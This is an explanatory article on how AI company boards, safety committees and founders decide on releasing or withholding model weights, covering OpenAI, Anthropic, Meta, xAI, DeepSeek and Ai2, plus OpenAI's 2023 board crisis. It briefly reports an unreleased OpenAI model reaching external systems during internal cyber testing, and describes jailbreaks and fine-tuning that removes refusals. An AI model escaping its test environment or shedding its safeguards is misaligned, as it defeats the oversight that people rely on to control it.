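# How the boards of AI companies decide on releasing or withholding models: composition, voting and conflicts of interest

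## What does a company's board have to do with releasing an AI model?

A corporation's board of directors holds final authority over it and appoints its chief executive. Boards seldom decide on individual products, but the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models, are a partial exception. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have both written safety policies that give directors some part in deciding whether to release these models, though often a smaller part than an outsider might expect.

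The boards are also unusual. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company that has held OpenAI's business since October 2025. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the directors. At other companies, a founder with enough votes can pick the board, as Mark Zuckerberg can at Meta.

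### The choices open to a company

A trained model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, so a release decision determines who can use the file and on what terms. The company can keep the model for its own employees. It can offer the model as a service, keeping the file on computers it controls while customers send requests over the internet. It can restrict that service to selected users, such as security firms whose identity it has checked. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, run and modify, which is an open-weight release (often called open-sourcing).

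The main difference between releasing a model's weights and offering the model as a service is what the company can still do afterwards. On its web page about changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) describes four layers of protection that it planned in October 2024 for more dangerous models: controls on who gets access, automatic filters on requests and answers, slower monitoring for signs of misuse, and a procedure for finding and patching "jailbreaks", the tricks by which users get a model past its restrictions. All four depend on the company running the model. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run them without the filters and can train the model further until it stops refusing harmful requests. The company can take down its download page, but it can't change or delete the copies people already have. If it offers the model as a service, it can switch the service off, although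 it can't undo what users have already done with the answers.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's procedure for models that might cause severe harm, treats publishing an existing model's weights as a change that can make earlier safety reports inapplicable and so require a new assessment. Under the framework, evaluators preparing for such a release should also try retraining the model, because outsiders will do the same.

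Keeping a model internal also carries risks, so a board that considered only launches would address some of them late. In August 2026 OpenAI tightened its research controls after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cyber testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a review of AI companies' safety practices, recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before a model spreads widely inside the company. By November the company had moved in that direction. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from sealed-off research environments to use by employees, and another before it goes to outside users. OpenAI also held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra,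 because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

### What directors are, and what they owe

A corporation's founding document is its charter, which states the corporation's purpose, its classes of stock and their voting rights. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, the charter is called the certificate of incorporation. The bylaws set procedures, such as how directors call a meeting and how many must attend. A board can delegate part of its work to a committee of its members, which has the powers that the board and these documents give it.

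Directors choose and oversee the chief executive, who runs the company and hires and manages its staff. A product launch is therefore an executive's decision unless some document or the board itself requires otherwise. The board can always order the chief executive to wait, or replace them, but it has to know about the launch and want to act.

All directors have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the corporation and its purpose. How they should use their authority depends on the type of organisation, for example when a new model would earn a great deal but carries a small chance of serious harm to people who will never be its customers.

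In an ordinary corporation, stockholders elect the directors, can remove them and can sue them, and companies often pay directors partly in stock. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether such directors may put the public ahead of stockholders. Anthropic took no position on that question when it announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), but argued that all these mechanisms push directors towards stockholders' financial interests. Directors could still delay a risky model. Their safest justification would be that the delay is good for the company in the long run, for example because it avoids lawsuits or a ruined reputation, and courts are generally reluctant to second-guess such business judgements.

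A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and a stated public benefit. The directors can therefore treat harm to outsiders as a reason in itself. Anthropic, a Delaware PBC, gives the decision whether to deploy a particular AI system as an example of where this balancing applies. But the law gives directors wide discretion in how they weigh these interests.

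A nonprofit has no stockholders. Its directors owe their loyalty to its purpose, and money matters only as a means to that purpose. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across most work, benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit director who thought the risky model went against that mission would have a duty to oppose its release, however much money it might make. OpenAI combines both forms, with a nonprofit board above a PBC.

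### How a model gets from testing to launch at OpenAI

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, appears to be the latest public text, though OpenAI was preparing a new version in August 2026, according to eWeek. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework covers severe harm from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs them during development.

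Evaluators first run automated tests on every frontier model that OpenAI plans to offer outside the company, and on some systems that only employees will use. They test a version that rarely refuses requests, because they want to know what a determined attacker could extract. Each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company.

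SAG can conclude whether the model has crossed a threshold, or it can ask for deeper work, such as laboratory studies or testing by outside experts. A model over the threshold also gets a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways it could lead to harm, the protections against each, how well those protections work and how much risk remains. SAG then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or recommends stronger safeguards or a different kind of release.

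OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership also appoints SAG's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who has the final say within the group. OpenAI says SAG has no ability to "filibuster", so leadership can decide without waiting for its view.

Directors come in at the end, if they come in at all. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board, has "visibility into processes", can review decisions and can demand reports from executives. The full board may reverse a decision or order a different course "where necessary". No step in the procedure makes a launch wait for a vote of either body. (The SSC has a further power to halt releases under the terms of the October 2025 restructuring. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) writes, with some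 scepticism, that it supposedly amounts to a right of approval.)

The simplest way to distinguish approval, a power to stop, and advice is to ask what happens when nobody acts. A launch that needs the board's approval cannot go ahead until the board gives it. If the board can only stop or reverse a launch, the launch goes ahead when the board does nothing or hears about it too late. Advice is not binding, so the chief executive can go ahead even if SAG objects.

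The power to reverse a release is also much less useful for some releases than for others. Directors who learn that a hosted service is dangerous can have it switched off, but withdrawing a model's weights after publication achieves very little. Directors therefore have to act before an open-weight release, yet OpenAI's written procedure has the same sequence for both kinds of release and includes no board vote before either.

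The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). This would be a large formal change, because the group's advice would become a required approval. Its practical value is harder to judge while leadership still picks the group's members and decides every year whether to keep them. The present rule also has an advantage, because one identifiable person answers for each launch and the board knows whom to hold responsible.

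OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in 2026 gives some idea of how much depends on the chief executive. Under the 2025 text, when a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had become its first model at that level and that it would release the model with stronger safeguards. Under the written procedure, SAG was to advise on whether those safeguards were good enough, and the chief executive was to decide. The directors could review the decision, but the procedure did not require them to vote, even at the highest threshold.

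The same people can change the Preparedness Framework. SAG reviews proposed amendments and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides. A companion document from May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, is meant to satisfy Californian and European law and has a lower threshold for harm, which includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI presents material changes to that document to the SSC and the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", which is closer to informing them than to asking for their approval. The Irish directors also oversee these risks for EU purposes, but the document refers to the Preparedness Framework for deployment decisions.

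OpenAI's November 2026 account doesn't make the directors' role any clearer. OpenAI writes that decisions at each stage of a model's progress "may be reviewed" with SAG and overseen by the SSC, but this wording leaves it unclear whether such review is routine or merely possible.

### Where Anthropic's directors and trustees have a vote

Version 3.4, the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8, 2026. It is the fourth revision since Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February. Much of the policy now relies on Risk Reports, in which the company estimates the risk from all its deployed models, and on a published roadmap of safety goals.

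Anthropic's board and the LTBT get a vote in one situation, when the company justifies proceeding partly by arguing that its model would add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that both bodies must approve the Risk Report if Anthropic uses this "marginal risk" argument. Strictly speaking, they approve the report and not the launch. But Anthropic would have trouble going ahead under its own policy without their approval, so the requirement may come close to a veto in this situation.

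Requiring a vote here is sensible because a company under competitive pressure will easily believe the argument that others are doing it anyway, and if every developer accepts that argument, nobody stops. OpenAI's framework similarly allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must confirm the facts, find no meaningful increase in overall risk, say publicly what it is doing and stay more protective than the rival. The conditions do not include board approval.

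The trustees' other powers concern information more than launches. Since version 3.2 of the policy (April 2026), the LTBT can request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the trustees' approval for its choice of reviewers. The company must also brief the trustees regularly, though the briefings give them no vote. The trust's special stock also entitles it to notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. Separately, Anthropic made explicit in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause development even where the policy does not require it, so a board that wanted to stop would not need a clause requiring a pause.

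Directors and trustees at both companies depend on test results that they cannot reproduce and that are not always reliable. Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, though it thought the resulting risk was low. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. As test results become less conclusive, release decisions depend more on who makes them and what those people stand to gain.

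### Why founders wanted a board with a mission

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. Anthropic's founders chose a PBC and later added the trust. The company's case for this structure rests on externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. Customers, employees and suppliers deal with a company directly and can bargain over terms, but the general public can't. If a model helps somebody attack a hospital's computers, the patients had no part in the sale of the service and no chance to negotiate over the risk. Investors and executives who own stock share in the revenue from a release and bear the cost of any delay. Anthropic reasoned that the larger the externalities, the worse a conventional board serves everyone else. It thought that AI's externalities might be larger than any before, with law and social norms lagging behind.

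Anthropic did not think PBC status was enough. It allows directors to consider the public, but the public can't hold them to it because stockholders are still the only ones who can elect, remove and sue them. Anthropic therefore created the trust, which changes who elects directors.

Anthropic's own account shows a weakness in this argument. The company holds that public benefit and commercial success usually go together, because safety research needs frontier models and frontier models need revenue. It expected the trustees to stay out of ordinary commercial strategy and focus on extreme events. That may well be right, but the same reasoning lets an executive argue that almost any launch serves the public, and someone has to notice when an ordinary launch has become an extreme event. Withholding a model that would have sped up medical research or helped defenders fix their software also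 harms people outside the company, so a public mission doesn't give a director a default reason to vote against release. Anthropic itself called the trust an experiment and was not yet ready to recommend it to others.

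## Who has decided to publish model weights, and did a board vote?

There appears to be no public record of a board voting on any of the releases described here. Chief executives and founders announced most of them, sometimes in a social media post. Companies rarely publish board minutes, so directors may well have discussed some of these releases in private. If a board wanted to reserve one kind of release for its own decision, open-weight releases would be a good choice, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

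### What OpenAI's founders meant by "open"

In June 2015, about six months before OpenAI launched, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk a plan for governing it. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where it wasn't obvious how to apply that standard, five people, including Altman and Musk, would decide, much as a board would. Musk agreed to the plan.

OpenAI's original certificate of incorporation committed it to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", which left it much discretion over when to do so. At the launch in December 2015, Musk argued that the best defence against misuse of AI was for as many people as possible to have it, so that no small group would hold all the power. Within weeks Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, emailed the other founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to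 building advanced AI. Musk replied "Yup" to the email. Sutskever worried that somebody unscrupulous with a great deal of computing power could use OpenAI's published work to build an unsafe system. He thought "open" meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was fine not to share the science, although sharing helped with recruitment in the meantime.

The email exchange included Altman and Musk, OpenAI's co-chairs at the time, but it was not a board resolution. Outsiders could not read it until OpenAI published it in March 2024, during its legal dispute with Musk. OpenAI did warn the public in its April 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing, but it did not explain who would decide when to publish less.

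### GPT-2 and the staged release

The first major case was GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text a user gave it. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but withheld the full version, citing the risk of fake news, impersonation and automated spam. It initially published the weights of a version about a twelfth of the size, then larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

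OpenAI spent the intervening months collecting evidence with researchers at four outside institutions. One of them, the Middlebury Institute, retrained GPT-2 on extremist writing and found that it could then produce convincing propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's output about 95% of the time. In August, two researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own replication of the full model, trained with roughly $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which made withholding the original less useful. By November, OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

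OpenAI explained these choices using "we" and did not name who made them. There is no public record of a vote by the directors. Staged release suits board oversight well, because it gave OpenAI four points at which directors could have reviewed new evidence and decided whether to continue, although none of the steps could be undone.

In 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3 only as a hosted service. It said that the service would help pay for further research, that few small companies could run such a large model themselves, and that hosting the model would let OpenAI respond to misuse. OpenAI had both safety and revenue reasons to keep the weights, so it is hard to tell from the decision which mattered more.

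### The tests before gpt-oss

OpenAI published no further weights for a large language model until August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. In January of that year, Altman had told Reddit users that he personally thought OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history on open source, and that not everyone at the company agreed. In July he postponed the release for more safety tests, noting that OpenAI couldn't withdraw the weights once they were published.

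OpenAI tested gpt-oss more seriously than it had tested GPT-2. To estimate the worst that someone could achieve with the model, the company's researchers retrained it as an attacker might, a method they called malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025). For biology, they trained the model to browse the web and rewarded it for success on tasks relevant to creating a biological threat. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking contests in which the solver must break into a prepared system to find hidden text.

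The retrained model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already rated below its "High" threshold in both areas. It may have added slightly to the biological capabilities available in open models, but other open models came close on most of the tests. According to OpenAI's model card, the technical document released with the model, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviewed the testing and concluded that even the retrained gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area. OpenAI therefore did not need to argue that rivals' models were just as dangerous.

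OpenAI tracks a third danger, AI that speeds up AI research, but the researchers did no malicious fine-tuning for it. They reasoned that the model was nowhere near the threshold and that a little extra training was unlikely to change this. That was probably a fair judgement in 2025. More generally, the tests show only what OpenAI's researchers could get out of the model with the methods they had that summer, while people who downloaded the weights can keep trying new methods for years.

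OpenAI also asked outsiders to check its approach. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and to SAG. Under OpenAI's terms, each recommendation had to concern better ways of drawing out dangerous capabilities, or additional tests, and OpenAI had to be able to carry it out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR was therefore reviewing the test method, and its brief did not include whether OpenAI should publish the model or any study that needed a few months.

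There is no documented board vote on gpt-oss, and OpenAI's procedure did not call for one. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) already had authority to delay a launch, but OpenAI's public account doesn't make clear whether the committee examined this release or let it pass without review. The researchers wrote that their results "contributed to" the decision, so other factors did too. Outsiders can follow the technical reasoning in considerable detail, but they can't see how anyone weighed it against the benefits and agreed to publish.

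### How Microsoft's contract limits the choice

A board's vote to publish a model's weights may not be enough if the company has already agreed to limits with an investor. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI since 2019 and held roughly 27% of OpenAI Group PBC after the restructuring. The agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced that October gave OpenAI the right to publish open-weight models that "meet requisite capability criteria". In the announcement, OpenAI did not explain the criteria or identify who judges whether a model meets them.

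The phrase could mean an upper limit on how capable the published models can be. At the time Microsoft had exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and its Azure cloud was the only one through which OpenAI could sell developers direct access to its models. If OpenAI published the weights of its best model, every rival cloud company could immediately offer it too, so Microsoft had an interest in limiting publication to weaker models. The criteria might instead concern safety, or combine safety with a limit on capability. The word "now" in the announcement suggests that the earlier terms were stricter, yet gpt-oss had come out almost three months before. Microsoft offered gpt-oss on its cloud from the first day, so it evidently didn't object to that release.

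Directors keep their legal authority under a contract of this kind. They could still vote to publish a model that failed the criteria, but OpenAI would then be in breach. Microsoft could sue for damages or ask a court to block the release, and directors would have to weigh those risks even if they were sure that publication served the mission. The restriction can prevent a release that the board wants, but it doesn't help a director who wants to stop one.

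Directors who accept a condition on open weights in a partnership agreement bind their successors, who may face a very different model and different rivals. Approving such an agreement may therefore be a board's most important decision about open weights, even when the condition takes up a single line. Windows Central reported that OpenAI and Microsoft have since revised their agreement and loosened its exclusivity, but it is unclear whether the condition on open weights survived.

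### When the founder decides

Meta's decisions have followed Mark Zuckerberg's views, which have changed with the company's position. Meta released the first Llama model in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access, and somebody leaked the weights online within about a week. That July, Meta published Llama 2 for most commercial uses, and it later published larger versions.

Zuckerberg explained his reasons in a public letter in July 2024. He didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed technology, the way its phone apps depend on Apple, and he thought open models would spread power more widely. He added that Meta doesn't make its money by selling access to models, so publishing them hurts its revenue less than it would hurt OpenAI's. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open sourced. Around the same time, the New York Times reported that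 leaders of Meta's new AI laboratory had discussed moving to closed models, and that any change would need Zuckerberg's approval. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model. In August it published the weights of a different model, Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg called for the United States to lower its barriers to open models.

Meta reviews its models before release. Under its *Frontier AI Framework*, from February 2025, a leadership team could approve a release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. No board vote on Llama or Muse appears to be public. A vote might not have changed much, because Zuckerberg has held about 61% of the shareholder votes in recent years, through shares that carry ten votes each. Directors who blocked a release he badly wanted could expect to lose their seats. Stockholders have some recourse in the courts. In autumn 2026 a lawsuit in Delaware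 challenged a change to Meta's share structure that would preserve his control, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), but a win for the plaintiffs would not create any rule about models.

In March 2024, less than two weeks after suing OpenAI for abandoning its founding purpose, Elon Musk posted that his company xAI would open source its Grok chatbot that week, and it did. In August 2025 he posted that xAI had published the weights of Grok 2.5. Commercial rivalry and an ongoing lawsuit gave him reasons to publish that had little to do with the model itself, and xAI published no safety assessment comparable to the one for gpt-oss.

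xAI's legal form seems to have made no difference to how it released model weights. It was a public benefit corporation when it published the first Grok weights. CNBC later reported that it had given up that status by May 2024, so it was an ordinary company when it released Grok 2.5. Elon Musk announced both releases in the same way.

*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) studies OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and proposes that corporate law require such startups to have a board-level AI safety committee. One clear benefit for open-weight releases is that somebody other than the founder would have to look at the evidence. But if the founder can still replace the committee's members, the committee would have the same weakness as OpenAI's SAG.

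DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, published the weights of its R1 reasoning model in January 2025 under a licence that allows almost any use. There is no known board vote on the release, and as a private company DeepSeek has little obligation to disclose how it decides. Its founder and controlling owner, Liang Wenfeng, had explained the policy of publishing models in a summer 2024 interview, saying that secrecy gave a company only a temporary advantage in a fast-moving field and that publishing brought respect and attracted talented people. DeepSeek published a safety assessment with the peer-reviewed version of its R1 paper in September 2025, eight months after releasing the weights.

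### A nonprofit that publishes by default

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started in 2014, publishes more of its work on models than any of these companies. When it released its OLMo language model in February 2024, it published the training data, code and records of the training process along with the weights. Ai2's purpose is to do research for the common good, and it treats openness as the way to achieve that. Other scientists need to see the training data to check claims about how it affects a model.

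Ai2 publishes its model weights by default, so a board vote would matter mostly if someone wanted to make an exception. OpenAI keeps its weights private unless someone makes a case for releasing them. Ai2's funding reinforces its default. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia committed $152 million to an Ai2 project to build open models for science. A director who later wanted to withhold one of those models would have to consider what the institute had promised its funders. Unlike OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, this commitment favours publication.

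Ai2's models have been smaller and less capable than the leading commercial ones, so its directors have had an easier decision. Its example doesn't show what a nonprofit committed to openness would do with a model that could seriously help someone make a biological weapon.

### Would Anthropic's trustees hear in advance?

Anthropic has kept the weights of its Claude models private. The company's charter gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) a right to notice of certain major actions, which might matter if Anthropic decided to release the weights. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic must notify the trust before actions such as transferring "a sufficiently capable model" or a majority of the shares. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), by three lawyers who helped design the trust,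 describes the right without mentioning models.

This paraphrase of the charter gives no test for how capable a model has to be, and it does not establish that Anthropic must tell the trustees before publishing weights. Lawyers usually speak of a transfer when property or rights pass to a particular recipient, so selling a model to another company would clearly qualify. In an open-weight release, the developer normally keeps ownership and gives everyone a licence, which on a narrow reading is not a transfer. There is a decent argument that publication should count too, because it gives up more control than a sale to one buyer, and it would be odd to warn the trustees only about the smaller loss. A definition in the charter could settle the matter either way.

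A right to notice is much weaker than a right to consent. The trustees would have to respond through the directors they elect and can generally remove, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its planned stock market listing. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reported that the 2024 version of the charter required five calendar days' notice for a transfer of shares with at least half the votes. If the period for models is similar, the trustees would have less than a week to understand a technical proposal and then persuade or replace the directors behind it. The charter may also have changed, since loops described it before the listing and expected Anthropic to amend it again.

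### Why the mission doesn't settle the vote

The strongest practical argument for publishing weights is that some research is impossible without them. Scientists who want to trace how a model reaches an answer need access to its internal calculations, as do those who study whether safety training survives further training. A hospital can run a published model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone. Customers can also switch to a published model if a supplier raises its prices or drops a product. Musk argued in 2015 that a few companies with exclusive control of very powerful AI would themselves be a danger. A board that keeps every strong model private contributes to that concentration of control, even if each decision looks cautious on its own.

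The arguments against publishing weights are that they can be misused and that publication is permanent. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger and colleagues, 2023) argued that some future models would probably be too dangerous to publish, and that developers could get many of the benefits in other ways, such as giving vetted researchers deeper access. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) in effect replied that risk should be measured by how much a published model adds to what people can already do with search engines and existing software. It found too little evidence to show a large added risk for most kinds of misuse. Both papers predate Astra, which OpenAI places at its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so a director today could accept either paper's reasoning without accepting its estimate of the danger.

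Permanence gives a director a reason to wait that doesn't depend on pessimism. A company that withholds a model this year can publish it next year, while a company that publishes has no second decision to make. But waiting is valuable only if the company expects to learn something that could change its mind, and it has costs in the meantime for the researchers and businesses that would have used the model. The argument also weakens if a rival is about to publish something equivalent. (One willing developer is enough, which creates a problem of its own when many boards decide separately.)

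Two directors of a nonprofit can both be fully committed to its mission to "benefit all of humanity" and still vote differently on whether to publish a model's weights. One might believe that defenders will use the published model to repair software faster than attackers can exploit it, and fear a future in which three or four companies control the technology. The other might expect attackers to move first and think competition between hosted services is enough to keep any one company in check. They disagree about facts and forecasts, which the mission does not address.

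OpenAI's purpose has stayed broadly the same since 2015, yet under it the organisation has championed openness, held back GPT-2, kept GPT-3 private and published gpt-oss. A more specific purpose can constrain directors more, as Ai2's commitment to open research does, but it also leaves them less room to change course if a model turns out to be much more dangerous than the founders expected.

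## Why was the OpenAI board's 2023 decision reversed?

There is no public record of OpenAI's directors voting to stop a release, but in November 2023 four of the six used a stronger power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They removed him on a Friday. By the following Tuesday night they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four were leaving the board. Part of their complaint was that they couldn't trust what he told them about releases and safety checks, though the vote wasn't about any particular model. It is still the clearest public case of OpenAI's board overruling its management.

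Much of the evidence came out later, at the spring 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Former directors and executives testified under oath before the judge dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported. Few of the witnesses were neutral. Some had lost their board seats when Altman returned, some had later run competing companies, and Altman was defending his job.

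### How four votes became enough

In 2023 the nonprofit OpenAI, Inc. governed all of OpenAI's activities, including the for-profit subsidiary in which Microsoft had invested. Investors and employees could not elect the nonprofit's directors, and Microsoft had no seat on its board.

The board had nine members at the start of 2023. Reid Hoffman (a co-founder of LinkedIn), Shivon Zilis (an executive at Musk's company Neuralink) and Will Hurd (a former congressman) left by the summer, and the board did not replace them. The six remaining directors were Altman, Brockman (the chair), the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo (who ran the question-and-answer site Quora), Tasha McCauley (a technology entrepreneur) and Helen Toner (a researcher at Georgetown University). OpenAI called these three independent and said its independent directors held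 no equity in the company.

Three departures shrank the board from nine members to six, which lowered the number of votes needed for a majority from five to four. In a sworn deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year but had not thought it feasible while most of the board was obviously friendly with Altman. The departures changed that. No one has said that any of the three left to make such a vote possible, but their unfilled seats helped make it so.

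Sutskever then sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He testified that one of the three, most likely D'Angelo, had asked him for it, and that most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He sent it as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away. Gold and Delouya (2026), in *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*, reported his trial testimony that he had spent months gathering the evidence.

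Toner gave a similar account in video testimony. According to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026), she said that Sutskever's approach to her was a starting point and that the directors acted on a "pattern of behavior", including Altman's resistance to board oversight, rather than on one event. She also had her own dispute with Altman over a paper she had co-written in October 2023, which seemed to compare OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. She says he lied to other directors to try to push her off the board, and that the directors were already talking seriously about firing him at the time. Sutskever testified that he had, at least at one point, supported asking her to leave.

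The directors could legally dismiss the chief executive without proof of misconduct or the investors' agreement. They voted to dismiss him at a meeting without Brockman, whom they also removed as chairman but expected to stay on as president.

The preparations were much less thorough. Toner says the directors told almost nobody except their lawyers, because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them. According to Brockman, Murati was the only member of management who knew in advance. The directors made her interim chief executive and began a search for a permanent one. OpenAI (2023) wrote in the announcement that the board anticipated "a seamless transition". The only reason the board gave the public was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, and it gave no example. When the Associated Press (2023) asked about the alleged lack of candour, a company spokesperson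 didn't immediately respond.

### What the directors said they had not been told

Toner's best-known example is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. She told a TED podcast in May 2024 that the board had no advance notice and learned about it on Twitter, according to the transcript in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. Zilis, who was a director at the time, testified in 2026 that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without any communication with directors, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reported. Her account agrees with Toner's on this point, although she is hardly a neutral witness, since she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children.

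OpenAI's executives may have had an innocent reason for not telling the board about ChatGPT before its release, which is that they thought of it as a new interface and not as a launch that needed the board's attention. OpenAI introduced it as a research preview, and developers could already pay to use closely related models. ChatGPT then gained more than 100 million users in two months. If executives decide which launches to mention, directors will hear about the ones that executives expect to be important, and in this case the executives badly underestimated ChatGPT.

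The disputes over GPT-4 concern safety approvals more directly. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB), an internal panel separate from the board of directors, which reviewed new models before release. In March 2025, Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal that Altman had told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the DSB had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found an approval for only one.

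Around the same time, according to Hagey, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before the DSB had approved it. Neither Altman nor Brockman mentioned this at a six-hour board meeting, and the outside directors found out when an employee stopped one of them on the way out. Because Microsoft ran the test, OpenAI's management may not have been responsible for the missing approval, but it could have told the board. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the Indian deployment among the red flags that led to the firing. Toner has also said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes on several occasions, and that directors therefore could not tell how well those processes worked.

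Murati provided the strongest first-hand evidence. In recorded testimony for the trial, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. She answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth. (Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, relayed this from The Verge.) Sutskever's memo described what was apparently the same episode, which involved GPT-4 Turbo, a faster version of GPT-4, but it isn't an independent source. He told OpenAI's lawyer that he had taken the story from Murati and had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion was in dispute. He didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. He said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is in such matters.

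Altman rejects the general charge. Two days after Toner's podcast interview was released, he said publicly that he disagreed with her recollection of events. At the trial he called himself honest and trustworthy. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he always told the truth, he replied that there had surely been times in his life when he hadn't, according to KIOS's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Gold and Delouya reported that he mostly responded to former directors' accusations by saying he was unaware of them or by asking the lawyer to direct him to specific testimony.

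Bret Taylor, who became the board's chair when Altman returned, replied to Toner for OpenAI. He said he was disappointed that she kept revisiting these issues, cited an outside review of the firing, and noted that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman back. He didn't say whether the board had known about ChatGPT.

### From Friday to Tuesday

Brockman resigned within hours of the announcement on November 17. That day, The Information reported that three more people were leaving, including research director Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). On Saturday, as investors and employees pressed for Altman's return, news outlets reported that the board wanted him and Brockman back.

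After the firing, OpenAI's executives met the directors and warned that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, which they said would go against its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied, in effect, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. That is a coherent position for a nonprofit director, whose duty is to the mission and not to the company. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that November 2023 was definitely not one of them. Her argument was also very unlikely to persuade the several hundred people whose jobs and savings depended on the company.

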